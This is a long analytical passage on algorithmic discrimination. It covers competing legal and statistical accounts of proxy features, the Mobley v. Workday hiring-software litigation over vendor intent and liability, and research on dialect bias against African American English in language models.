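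Johnson's distinction allows a model to use a proxy without a purpose, but it is less clear that using a feature about women amounts to treating someone worse because she is a woman. A librarian who sends every book over a certain size to the basement may send down many books about women, but does not choose them for their subject. Similarly, a fitted model responds to whether a term appears, whatever the term is about. Johnson could answer that discrimination must also explain the selection. But "explain" then has a causal sense, and the theory becomes a causal definition of discrimination that counts only the pathways that began in injustice.

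### Deliberate use, and features that are part of race

Under the rule in *Feeney*, a feature is a proxy only if somebody chose it for its connection to the protected trait. None of the three examples meets this condition, because nobody chose the college, the postcode or the support group in order to exclude anyone.

Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, argues that some features that correlate with race are part of what race is. They therefore can't stand in for race, because a proxy has to be something other than what it represents. On this "thick constructivist" account, to be Black is to occupy a certain social position, which people assign based on physical traits and which shows up in statistical regularities, perhaps in where people live or how much they earn. A model that acts on those regularities therefore acts on race itself. The same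 conception of race underlies the modularity problem, the objection that nobody can vary race alone.

In a segregated city, a postcode could well be part of a racial position. It is harder to say whether attending a women's college is part of being a woman, since most women never attend one. Joining a support group is surely not part of carrying a gene. The account also needs a principle for deciding which correlates of race count as part of race. Without one, it risks blurring the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, as Kohler-Hausmann's definition does.

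Hellman thinks courts can often avoid this dispute. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, a court can treat that as discrimination against disabled people without deciding whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or an aspect of it.

| Account of a proxy | Women's college | Postcode | Support group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation above 0.4 | No | Yes | No |
| Predictive power comes only from the trait | Only if it predicts nothing among women | No | Yes |
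| Predictive power comes partly from the trait | Yes | No | Yes |
| A history of injustice explains its use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Somebody chose it for its link to the trait | No | No | No |
| It is part of the trait | Unclear | Yes | No |

### Perfect proxies

A model with enough data may find a combination of features that provides all the predictive information race would have provided, so that adding race to the model would change nobody's classification. Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, call this a perfect proxy. They are concerned with criminal sentencing, where courts have used tools with a short list of factors. One tool predicts violence from 12 factors, including age, marital status and alcohol abuse. A model with far more data could come much closer to a perfect proxy.

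A feature can be a perfect proxy in this sense without revealing anyone's race. The lender's postcodes qualify, because race adds nothing to the prediction once the postcode is known, even though 300 of the 1,000 Black applicants live in the North. The women's college does not qualify, because men succeeded more often than the women who went to other colleges. Prince and Schwarcz would classify both examples the opposite way, because they check whether the feature still predicts anything once the protected trait is in the model, while Davies and Douglas check whether the trait still predicts anything once the feature is included.

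They say that whether using a perfect proxy is direct discrimination depends on what "on the basis of race" means. If it means that the concept of race has to play a part in the decision, using the proxy may not be direct discrimination. If it means only that race causes the treatment, this is direct discrimination whenever race causes the features that make up the proxy. They set this question aside and ask whether using a perfect proxy is as wrong as using race openly.

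Some explanations of why discrimination is wrong do not distinguish the two. If racial profiling is wrong because people cannot control their race, the same objection applies to most sentencing tools, which rely on things like age or a parent's crimes. If it is wrong because it ignores individual differences, a detailed model is less objectionable than a crude one, whether or not it includes race. Davies and Douglas conclude that on some other explanations a perfect proxy is worse than an imperfect one, and on some it is plausibly as bad as race itself. This is most convincing for theories based on harm, because a defendant gets the same sentence whether the tool uses race or a perfect proxy for it.

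However, the definition does not distinguish stand-ins from innocent explanations. Suppose women do worse than men in a warehouse job only because they can lift less on average. A lifting test would then be a perfect proxy for sex, since adding sex would not improve the predictions, but this is because the test already measures what the job requires.

### Hellman's reply

In her October 2025 draft, Hellman argues that no fact about the world settles which account of proxies is correct. People use the word for statistical, historical and deliberate connections, and each use is legitimate. When we wonder whether the support group is a proxy for the gene, she suggests, we really want to know whether the law should treat refusing to insure its members like refusing to insure carriers. Calling a feature a proxy in this normative sense means that using it requires as strong a justification as using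 the protected trait would, though using it may still be justified.

Hellman compares proxies for sex to proxies in voting. Sarah cannot attend a club meeting, so she appoints Paul to vote for her. He is her proxy because she chose him, however much or little they have in common. If the rules let the club's president choose someone for her, we would doubt that this person was really her proxy, because a vote is supposed to express the member's own will. What counts as a proxy vote therefore depends on what voting is for. Similarly, Hellman argues, what counts as a proxy for sex depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects sex.

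Someone who defines discrimination by the decisionmaker's reasons can recognize only deliberate proxies. A causal definition is compatible with all the main accounts of proxies, so the choice between them depends on why the law protects the trait. Hellman accepts a causal definition and, as in her example of first-generation students, asks what the use of a feature expresses. She concludes that Wellesley is a proxy for sex, because excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Postcodes are a less clear case, but they are plausibly a proxy for race because people associate refusing loans by area with that practice's racial history. Her account depends on people making that association, so a history that everyone had forgotten would not be enough.

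Hellman also questions Johnson's method. Johnson tests her theory on cases that feel "morally dubious", assuming that this feeling indicates a real explanatory link between the feature and the protected group. Hellman suspects that the feeling reflects a judgment about how we ought to treat the feature. Hellman may be right, but Johnson can still use moral reactions to look for such a link without defining the link by them, just as a doctor can use pain to locate an injury without defining an injury as whatever hurts.

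Hellman is right that a court needs to know what follows from calling something a proxy. But on her account, calling the college a proxy cannot be a reason to treat it like sex, because the label only means that we should. Her test is also little help with most of what a model uses. Marking someone down for not writing "executed" expresses nothing about women, yet it could lower women's ratings just as the college did. Few of the 50,000 terms in Amazon's models have any social meaning.

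### Proxy capacity and proxy use

Computer scientists have looked for tests they can run on every feature. Weerts and colleagues adopt the computer scientist Michael Tschantz's distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use. Proxy capacity is how well one can infer a protected attribute from a feature, and proxy use is how much the feature affects the model's predictions. After Amazon made its programs neutral to the word "women's", they no longer used the word, though one could still infer an applicant's sex from it just as well.

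If a model is a weighted sum, the weight on a feature shows how much the model uses it. For more complicated models, you can change the feature and see whether the prediction changes. Kilbertus and colleagues also let everything the feature influences change with it. Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiring model that gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject but a lot to years of programming experience. Computer science students start programming earlier, so changing the subject also changes the experience, which changes the score.

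Kilbertus and colleagues prove that deleting a proxy is enough to avoid proxy discrimination if the proxy does not influence any of the remaining features. A résumé rarely meets that condition. The college someone attended influences which clubs, teams and prizes they can list, so deleting the names of two colleges would leave many traces of them.

*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* defines a proxy as a component of a model that both correlates closely with the protected attribute and influences the output. It gives an efficient method for finding such components in linear regressions.

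### A test for revealing values

The latest test, published in November 2026, measures capacity only. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes how lenders now sort features into green, yellow and red lists, partly by judgment and partly by how well a feature correlates with group membership. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, objects that an average measure can miss a feature that reveals nothing about most people and a great deal about a few. The women's college is like that. His test therefore divides a feature into values or ranges, written R, and flags the feature if the share of group members in any of them reaches a threshold:

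max over R of P(Z = 1 | X in R) ≥ T

Here X is the feature and Z = 1 means that a person belongs to the group. The same threshold would not suit every group. If half of all applicants belong to the group, a threshold of 95 percent flags a value that is 19 times as common among members as among other people. If only 3 percent belong to it, the value would have to be about 614 times as common. Sharma fixes this ratio instead, calls it B, and calculates the threshold from it:

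T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants.

In the three running examples, the ratio is 3.5 for the South postcode, where 70 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of white applicants live. It is 76 for the support group, which includes 4 of the 50 carriers and 1 of the 950 other applicants. For the women's college it is infinite, since no man went there. A cutoff of 19 would flag the college and the support group but not the postcode, which had the highest correlation of the three. (Five members are too few for a reliable estimate, and Sharma warns about rare values.)

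Lenders usually delete a feature once they have identified it as a proxy, and lose whatever else it predicted. Sharma proposes adjusting the feature instead. A second model uses the other features to learn a correction for each person. The correction changes the feature as little as possible while making it reveal less about group membership in the range where it reveals most. On artificial data, the test detected proxies that an average measure missed. The adjusted features revealed less about group membership, and keeping them gave better predictions than deleting the features. Sharma obtained similar results on a public dataset.

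The test checks one feature at a time, which would be a serious weakness for a tool like Amazon's. A verb twice as common on men's résumés as on women's would pass easily, but ten such verbs, if they occurred independently, would appear together about a thousand times as often on men's résumés. The test's users must also choose the cutoff, B. Sharma suggests setting it by reference to features such as credit scores, which differ between demographic groups but which lenders have agreed are acceptable. A lender that does this has already decided which features to accept, much as Hellman would expect.

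### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

A test from insurance turns Prince and Schwarcz's idea into a regression. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, fit two equations to the prices that an insurer quotes:

price = μ + φW + γX + error

price = μ′ + φ′W + κA + γ′X + error

W is the suspected proxy, X the accepted rating factors, and A the protected attribute. If φ, the coefficient on W, changes when A is added to the equation, W was absorbing part of A's influence. The same test can be applied to the hypothetical employer, with success in place of price. When sex is added, the coefficient on the women's college goes from −11 points to zero if 8 graduates succeeded, and from −22 to −12.5 if 6 did. The coefficient on the lender's postcode does not change. The test thus treats being a proxy as a matter of degree instead of a choice between "only" and "at least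 in part".

Huang and Hooker applied it to ProPublica's data on 34 car insurers. Each insurer had quoted a price for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry, in up to 923 Illinois zip codes. The suspected proxy was the state's figure for the average cost of claims in each zip code, and the protected attribute was whether at least half the residents were not white.

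Auditors usually treat the two estimates of φ as independent when they test whether the change could be due to chance. But both estimates come from the same quoted prices, so most of the random variation affects them equally and cancels out of the difference. Correcting for this made the margin of error 92 percent smaller on average. The change was statistically significant for all 34 insurers under the corrected formula and for none under the usual one. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 insurers whose coefficient changed by more than 10 percent, a threshold they describe as their own judgment. The largest change was 22 percent.

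They also compared prices directly. After adjusting for the state's risk figure and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, every insurer charged $34 to $158 more a year in zip codes where most residents were not white. The data describe areas, not individual customers, and the insurance industry disputes that the state's figure reflects each company's own risks.

The flags are less informative than the price gap. By the standard omitted-variable formula, the change in φ equals κ, the price gap that remains after adjusting for risk, multiplied by how closely W tracks A. If there is such a gap, any variable that tracks an area's racial makeup will therefore produce a change, whether or not the insurer uses it. If an insurer added a surcharge in those zip codes for some other reason, the test would flag the state's risk figure, even though removing that figure from the insurer's formula would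 leave the surcharge in place.

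## Mobley v. Workday: whose intent counts when software screens applicants

Derek Mobley graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, an all-male, historically Black college in Atlanta. The college and graduation year on his résumé suggest his race, sex and age, even if it doesn't state them. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, a business software firm, and none hired him. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

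Amazon built its recruiting tool for itself, so one company chose the data, saw the results and decided whether to rely on them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, these roles were split between different companies, so a court looking for intent has to decide whose intent to examine.

### The ruling of July 2024

Mobley's original complaint accused Workday of both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. According to Law and the Workplace's *Applicant Files Class Action Suit Over Alleged AI Tool Discrimination in Hiring* (2023), he alleged that the tools let employers act on "discriminatory and subjective judgments". Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024), one problem was that he had not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms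 or both.

In the new version, Winston and Cooks's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), his lawyers alleged that if Workday's tools detect that an employer disfavors members of a protected group, the tools recommend fewer people from that group. Such a tool would pass on the employer's prejudice even if nobody at Workday shared it. The lawyers also alleged that Workday had consciously failed to build in safeguards, and they called that failure intentional. As evidence that software had made the decisions, they listed the times when rejections arrived. One night in January 2022, Mobley applied for a job at Unum at 12:55 a.m. and had been rejected by 1:50 a.m.

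Judge Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, July 12, 2024) let the disparate-impact claims proceed. At this stage, Mobley only had to allege facts making it plausible that a specific practice had caused a disparity. He met that standard by alleging more than 100 rejections from employers in many industries, with Workday as the common factor. One rejection was for a job at Hewlett Packard that called for the same qualifications as the contract job he already had there.

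She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, which required intent on Workday's part. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' discriminatory effects, but the federal appeals court for the region requires more than awareness, much as *Feeney* does for legislatures. He may ask to restore the claims if discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, turns up proof of intent. She did find it plausible that the tools themselves could use his college, graduation year and work history to "perceive" his race and that he was over 40.

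### The vendor as the employers' agent

Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it only supplies software. Judge Lin held that a company becomes an agent when employers hand it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants, and that it makes no difference whether people or software do the work. The maker of a spreadsheet is not an agent, even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. (She rejected a separate claim that Workday is an employment agency, since Mobley had not plausibly alleged that it finds candidates for employers.)

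At the hearing, the judge had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, while the employers using it do not. The lawyer agreed that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. If the law did not cover the vendor either, it seems nobody would be liable, even though the vendor meant to exclude those graduates.

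That is a good argument for covering vendors, but in the example one company has both the knowledge and the aim. Suppose instead that an employer trains a vendor's tool on a workforce it has deliberately kept young. The employer has the aim, and the vendor supplies the means without knowing of that aim. Mobley had also claimed under California law that Workday aided discrimination by employers. Judge Lin dismissed that claim because Mobley had not identified any employer that discriminated, or alleged that Workday knew of one.

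On June 22, 2026, however, Judge Lin refused to dismiss new claims under the same California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be held liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. Judge Lin also let one plaintiff argue that hiring tools infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Workday told HR Dive that its tools look only at job qualifications and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

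### One policy or thousands of decisions

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California opened Mobley's age claim to other applicants aged 40 and over (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). One disputed tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday objected that no single policy applied to everyone, because employers can switch such features off or ignore them. Judge Lin answered that if the recommendations were biased, older applicants had to compete "on unequal footing" regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations.

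More than 15,000 people joined the age-discrimination collective. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for a wider class action, and on November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday argues that it only sells software and that employers made all the decisions in dispute. It says that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each customer configures them, and that there is no evidence the features scored most of the people who joined. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools disadvantage anyone.

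Workday argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This does not show that the features had no effect. Suppose employers without the tool interview 10 percent of younger applicants and 8 percent of older ones, and switching it on lowers the second figure to 5 percent. The gap more than doubles, yet older applicants are rejected over 90 percent of the time either way. People who join such a lawsuit have also nearly always been rejected everywhere they applied. A proper test would compare interview rates by age before and after employers switched the tool on.

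Mobley's own record has the same limitation. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports figures that the plaintiffs take from a Workday witness. In 2024 there were more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application independently had that chance of success, about one person in 2,700 would get no offer from 100 applications. So his record is unusual, but applicants' chances differ, and the same weakness will often put off several employers.

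### Where intent could lie

Several people make decisions between the first line of code and the rejection email, and different evidence would show intent in each.

| Who | What they decide | What would suggest an aim to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The target, the training data and the features | Messages about whom to keep out, or a target they picked after seeing which group it would hurt |
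| The vendor's managers | What to sell, test and repair | Offering customers a way to avoid older applicants, or repairing faults only when younger applicants lose out |
| The employer | Whether to switch the tool on and how far to follow it | Adopting it because of whom it rejects, or overruling low scores only for younger applicants |
| The model | Nothing, unless producing a score counts as deciding | Experiments can reveal which words change the score, but not why anyone wanted that (whether a model can have reasons is a separate question) |

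One person's intent can be enough even if the person who makes the final decision is innocent. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor sets out to get someone fired and an unbiased manager does the firing, relying on the supervisor's reports. A developer who builds a tool to keep older people out is like the supervisor, and a recruiter who trusts its scores is like the manager. But the supervisor in *Staub* worked for the employer, so a court would need something like Judge Lin's agency ruling to connect the vendor to the employer's decision.

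### Fitting a model and using it

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that software can make intent easier to find. They distinguish two algorithms that people often confuse: the trainer, which produces a rule from past data, and the screener, which applies that rule to new applicants. The screener may be too complicated for anyone to understand, but a court can still examine what people gave the trainer: an outcome to predict, a set of features and a sample of past cases. A manager who says "I chose the best candidate" can hide a motive even from himself, whereas a design team's choice of target is a definite act by particular people at a particular time.

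A court can also have the model retrained with different design choices. Suppose a vendor trained a model for sales jobs on managers' ratings, and it advances 50 of every 100 younger applicants and 30 of every 100 older ones. If it were trained on actual sales instead, it would advance 45 and 40. Then 15 of the 20 points in the original gap come from the choice to train on ratings, and the court can ask whoever made that choice to explain it. The remaining five points might come from the features, the sample or a real difference in sales. Kleinberg and colleagues think that any gap left after bias is removed from all the design choices reflects disadvantage in society, not discrimination by the designer.

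Refitting shows what effect a choice had, but not why the developers made it. If they tried both targets and wrote that using ratings would screen out older applicants, they had the aim that the law requires. But if they never considered using sales, the same 15 points are evidence only that they chose ratings out of habit.

The argument also works only if firms keep records and plaintiffs can get them, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues call for rules on record-keeping. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over the data from its bias tests. As Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by advertising that it tests its tools. It also did not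 have to produce its customers' applicant records because it does not control them, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

Under the ruling, Workday still had to produce reports on the makeup of its own workforce, which bear on what it knew because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. A lawyer's involvement in testing for bias also does not make the choice of target secret. But Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies run bias tests under their lawyers' direction. If companies take that advice, plaintiffs will often be unable to read the documents most likely to reveal what a vendor knew.

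### Masking, ignorance and doing nothing

A prejudiced designer can use the same design choices to hide deliberate discrimination. Barocas and Selbst (2016), whose article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* appears in Mobley's complaint, call this masking. The designer picks a target, a sample or features that will exclude a group, then blames the model for the exclusion. Every choice can have a respectable explanation, for instance that managers' ratings are a normal measure of performance.

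A complete log of the models a team tried would make masking harder. Suppose a team fits 20 equally accurate models and picks the one with the largest gap between older and younger applicants. A team that paid no attention to age would pick that model one time in 20. The chance of it doing so three years in a row would be one in 8,000, provided that the models did not differ in some other way that mattered to the team. A masker's obvious response is to experiment privately and log only the chosen model, so Kleinberg and colleagues' approach works best against people who did not expect anyone to examine their records.

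It fails against a vendor that never collects applicants' ages and never tests for a gap, because that vendor has no documents about one. Courts in some areas of law treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but that would not help Mobley, because even actual knowledge is not intent. The privilege can also keep people inside a company ignorant. The law firm Houston Harbaugh quotes Workday as saying it restricted access to its bias tests to people who needed them to give legal advice. If a company follows that policy strictly, the engineers who could fix a tool may never learn that it needs fixing.

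Keeping a tool after learning of its disparity is the most difficult of these cases. Under *Feeney*, and under the rule that Judge Lin applied, people who renew a tool knowing its effects may still be acting in spite of them. Their conduct in other situations is better evidence of intent. If a vendor repairs a fault within a week when it hurts applicants under 40, but takes a year to repair a similar fault that hurts those over 40, the applicants' age probably explains the difference. That looks like ordinary disparate treatment, even if nobody set out to exclude older people. A vendor that is equally slow to repair every fault avoids that conclusion, however much harm it does.

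### Refusing an equally accurate alternative

Many different models usually predict an outcome about equally well, but they can differ a good deal in how many people from each group they reject (Black, Koepke and colleagues, *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, 2024). A company that settles on the first accurate model it finds may therefore be causing a disparity that brings it no benefit. Black and colleagues argue that companies covered by civil rights law should have a duty to search reasonably for a less discriminatory model. They argue that this duty should not fall on plaintiffs, who cannot search without the data.

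Their argument concerns disparate impact, where refusing an alternative already has legal consequences. Under Title VII, an employer can justify a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, but still loses if it refuses an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparate impact. (This would not help the 15,000 people in the age group. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* in 2005, the Supreme Court held that the law on age requires only that the employer's choice be reasonable, not that no better option exist.)

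Whether a refusal is also evidence of intent depends on how often innocent companies refuse. The Supreme Court encouraged the inference in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) when it said that proof of a suitable alternative would be evidence that an employer was using its test as a "pretext" for discrimination. Suppose that 5 percent of vendors want to exclude a group, that 95 percent of those would turn down an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, and that only 20 percent of the others would. A refusal then raises the probability that a vendor wants to exclude the group from 5 to 20 percent, which is reason to ask questions but far from proof.

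An innocent vendor might refuse because switching costs money, or because it doubts that the new model will stay as accurate on future applicants. Because of the Justice Department's July 2025 memorandum, a cautious lawyer might also advise a company with federal funding against switching models to narrow a gap. If that advice led 80 percent of innocent vendors to refuse, a refusal would raise the probability only from 5 to 6 percent. Refusal is the strongest evidence when the alternative is also better on ordinary grounds, such as predicting sales more accurately.

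### Reasonable care in place of intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging the conduct of AI systems by objective standards, instead of looking for intentions in the software, and holding the people and companies behind the systems responsible. They point out that much of the law makes liability depend on a state of mind that present AI systems lack, so replacing people with software could put harmful conduct beyond the law's reach. Under their approach, using a program instead of an employee should not lighten anyone's duty. The law could presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions, or it could require reasonable care, as it does of drivers.

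Judge Lin reasoned in a similar way about agency when she refused to distinguish software from human decisionmakers. She did not extend this reasoning to intent, and presuming that Workday intended whatever it could foresee would contradict the precedents she had to follow. A duty of care would be a bigger change but a cleaner one. Courts would ask whether a vendor tested its tool, looked for alternatives and repaired the faults it found. A vendor that chose not to look for faults would be in a worse position than one that did, which would reverse the incentive that the intent rule creates.

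Many people will object that carelessness is not discrimination. If Eidelson is right that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful, a vendor that forgot to run a test has done something less serious than one that meant to exclude older applicants. Moreau's distinction between paying for harm and deserving blame partly answers this objection. A careless vendor could owe compensation without facing the penalties or label that go with intent, just as the law already treats a negligent driver differently from a murderer.

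A vendor also cannot take reasonable care to test for unfair disparities until someone has said which disparities are unfair, and the COMPAS dispute showed that equalizing one measure can rule out equalizing another. A regulator could settle this by choosing a measure. But if it chose the gap in selection rates, the duty of care would be close to disparate-impact law, except that a company that had taken every sensible precaution would not be liable for the gap that remained. Opponents of disparate-impact law would presumably resist such a duty for many of the same reasons.

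### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so a president cannot repeal it but can tell agencies not to enforce it. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs the federal government to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had supported Mobley in court in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the commission has since deleted the AI guidance it cited in that case. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact.

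Other agencies changed their rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organizations that receive federal money. The department can no longer act on a disparity under those regulations, and private plaintiffs have been unable to since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court limited them to claims of intentional discrimination. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also moved to remove disparate impact from its rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which would affect lenders like the one with two postcodes.

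Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and under state laws such as California's. Age claims are less secure, because two federal appeals courts have held that the disparate-impact rule in the federal age discrimination law protects employees but not job applicants. Judge Lin disagreed in 2024 and, HR Dive reports, did so again in March 2026. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, so a higher court could still end the age claim after years of litigation.

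Supporters of the executive order argue that disparate impact amounts to a presumption of guilt based on statistics. An employer with a gap in its hiring figures faces an expensive lawsuit even if it treated every applicant by the same standard, and the cheapest protection is to close the gap by considering race. In their view, people who lose jobs that way are victims of the discrimination Title VII forbids, and the law should punish only those who mean to discriminate. A plaintiff can still offer a disparity as evidence of intent.

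Defenders reply that an employer can keep a test it shows to measure ability to do the job, unless there is a better one, so the presumption is not one of guilt. They add that under an intent rule, applicants must prove what only the company knows. Mobley learned of his rejections from emails that gave no reasons, and he cannot see the tests that would reveal what Workday knew. In *Griggs*, the Court struck down the diploma requirement without requiring proof that anyone had wanted it to keep Black workers out.

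The worry about quotas is serious, because hiring by race would be the simplest way for a nervous employer to close a gap. It applies less to software, because a vendor that finds an equally accurate model with a smaller gap can adopt it without giving anyone a bonus for race, and all applicants face the same rule. But the executive order removes much of the federal pressure to look for such a model, and the July memorandum makes it risky for organizations with federal funding to choose one for its smaller gap.

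The importance of intent will then depend on who is able to sue. An agency can demand records from many employers and compare them, and so can a large class of applicants with a court's help. If Judge Lin refuses to certify the class and splits up the group suing over age discrimination, each applicant will still have the right to prove disparate impact but will have to pay for the statistics alone. For most of them, the only affordable evidence would be a document in which someone admitted intending to exclude them.

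## Dialect bias in language models: whether a model can have reasons

A large language model is a statistical model that predicts the next word of a text. Developers fit it to a very large collection of writing, then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers to make it more helpful and less offensive. An employer can ask such a model in plain English whether to interview someone, and it will produce a decision and an explanation. Because a language model produces written explanations, it takes more argument to show that it has no reasons than it did for the postcode model, which contained nothing resembling a reason, even a tacit one.

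### The same message in two dialects

People often judge character by how someone speaks. Sociolinguists measure this by playing recordings in different dialects and asking listeners what the speakers are like. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method for language models, using prompts that never mention race. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States, and translated each into standard American English. In one pair, a phrase about bad dreams changes from "be feelin too real" to "feel too real".

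The researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be", and compared the probabilities of possible next words. For a word x, the measure is the average over the texts of

log [P(x | African American English) / P(x | standard English)]

It is above zero for words that the model links more closely with African American English.

The study covered twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The jobs the models linked most closely with African American English included cook, soldier and guard, while those for standard English included psychologist, professor and economist. The strength of a job's link with the dialect accounted for only about 19 percent of the variation in job prestige. In a mock trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction 68.7 percent of the time if the text was in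 African American English and 62.1 percent if it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English.

A tweet about bad dreams is not evidence of a crime, so the rates themselves mean little. The gaps between dialects are more informative, although these figures combine the translated pairs with a second set of tweets in which the dialects also differed in topic. Results were similar for both sets.

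When the prompt asked directly about African Americans, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most strongly associated with them were all positive, such as "brilliant". The adjectives most strongly associated with the dialect were all negative, such as "lazy". Training on human ratings seems to have changed only the answers to direct questions. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favorability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For the dialect, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance.

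### Newer models

The gap persists in models newer than GPT-4. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short personal introductions. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the introduction was in African American English, by 30 percentage points on average. Yet when Törnberg changed only the name, all 19 rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the name bias that auditors usually look for and left the less visible dialect bias in place.

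The direction of the dialect gap is more certain than its size. Törnberg wrote only 15 pairs of introductions, using a list of nine grammatical features. Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more such features drew stronger stereotypes from language models. Many people who speak the dialect at home write their job applications in standard English.

An employer may have a good reason to want standard English in letters to customers. That reason could justify a lower rating for professional tone, where Törnberg found a gap of 77 points, but not the lower ratings for intelligence that 16 of the 19 models gave, let alone a conviction.

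Dialect bias can grow when a model compares applicants directly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate two dialect versions of the same tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. For one model, DeepSeek-V3, the standardized differences between the dialects were on average about 50 percent larger when it rated both versions side by side than when it rated each one alone. A recruiter who asks a model to rank applicants is also asking it to compare them side by side.

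Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect in a side-by-side prompt often widens the gap further. They present this as contradicting the earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models answered favorably when asked openly about African Americans. But Kondapally and colleagues labeled a tweet as African American Vernacular English, which names a dialect rather than a group of people. Developers may have trained models not to insult African Americans without training them to respect the dialect.

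### Prejudice or unfamiliarity

A model might rate the dialect poorly because it associates the dialect with Black people, or because its training data contained less of it and the model rates unfamiliar writing poorly. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, provide evidence for both. They gave ten models 260 sentences in four kinds of English and measured the probability of adjectives describing a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate. Negative adjectives became more likely after African American English and Nigerian Pidgin, and less likely after the formal English of educated Nigerians. These scores correlate at 0.92 with how unpredictable each kind of English was to the models. However, the correlation is based on only four points, and the score for one of them, standard American English, is zero by definition.

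Some of the results look more like confusion than prejudice. Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely as descriptions of a roommate. But unfamiliarity alone does not explain why the description of a neighbor whose probability rose most was "foreign" after Nigerian Pidgin and "shady" after African American English. All these effects were small, only modestly larger than those of replacing "likes red" with "likes blue".

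*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that a standard English continuation was more predictable to all six models tested, even after a passage in African American English. Later training may add to the problem. Developers often train with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models frequently score African American English below comparable text in standard English.

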